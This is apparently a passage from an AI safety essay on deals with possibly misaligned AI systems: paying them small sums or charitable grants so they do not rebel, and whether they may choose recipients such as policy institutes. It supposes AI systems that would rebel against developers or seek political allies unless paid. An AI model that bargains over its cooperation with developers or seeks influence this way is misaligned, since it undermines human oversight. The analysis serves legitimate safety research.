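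For some systems, though, the extra cost of limiting their giving is tiny. In the main example in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a developer needed to pay a system only about 10 cents a day to keep it from rebelling. If limits on its giving halved the value of money to the system, the developer could pay it 20 cents a day instead.

Single grants may even make an offer more attractive to an AI system. The law gives the system little protection, so it has reason to fear that people will take back its money or break a long-term promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors short-term payments that the system can verify and people can't reverse. A grant that a charity has already received and spent meets these conditions much better than a promise to renew the grant for twenty years. A single grant works best when people can immediately check the system's side of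 the deal, such as when it gives them evidence that it is misaligned.

Payment also doesn't have to involve grants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI system what it wants when that takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously and satisfying it doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. For example, a system that mainly wants high scores in training could receive them without any charity becoming dependent on it.

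If an AI system can't choose which organizations receive its money, how much that weakens a deal depends on what the system wants. A system that cares about animals would lose fairly little if it could still direct money to animal welfare. But a system that wanted allies among policy institutes would lose nearly everything, and might refuse the deal. Its refusal would be weak evidence of bad intentions, because a well-meaning system might also have a good reason to prefer a particular institute. Developers would have to decide whether the system's cooperation was worth the risk of letting it choose. They could instead offer more money for a cause, or allow one grant to the institute and rule out renewal.
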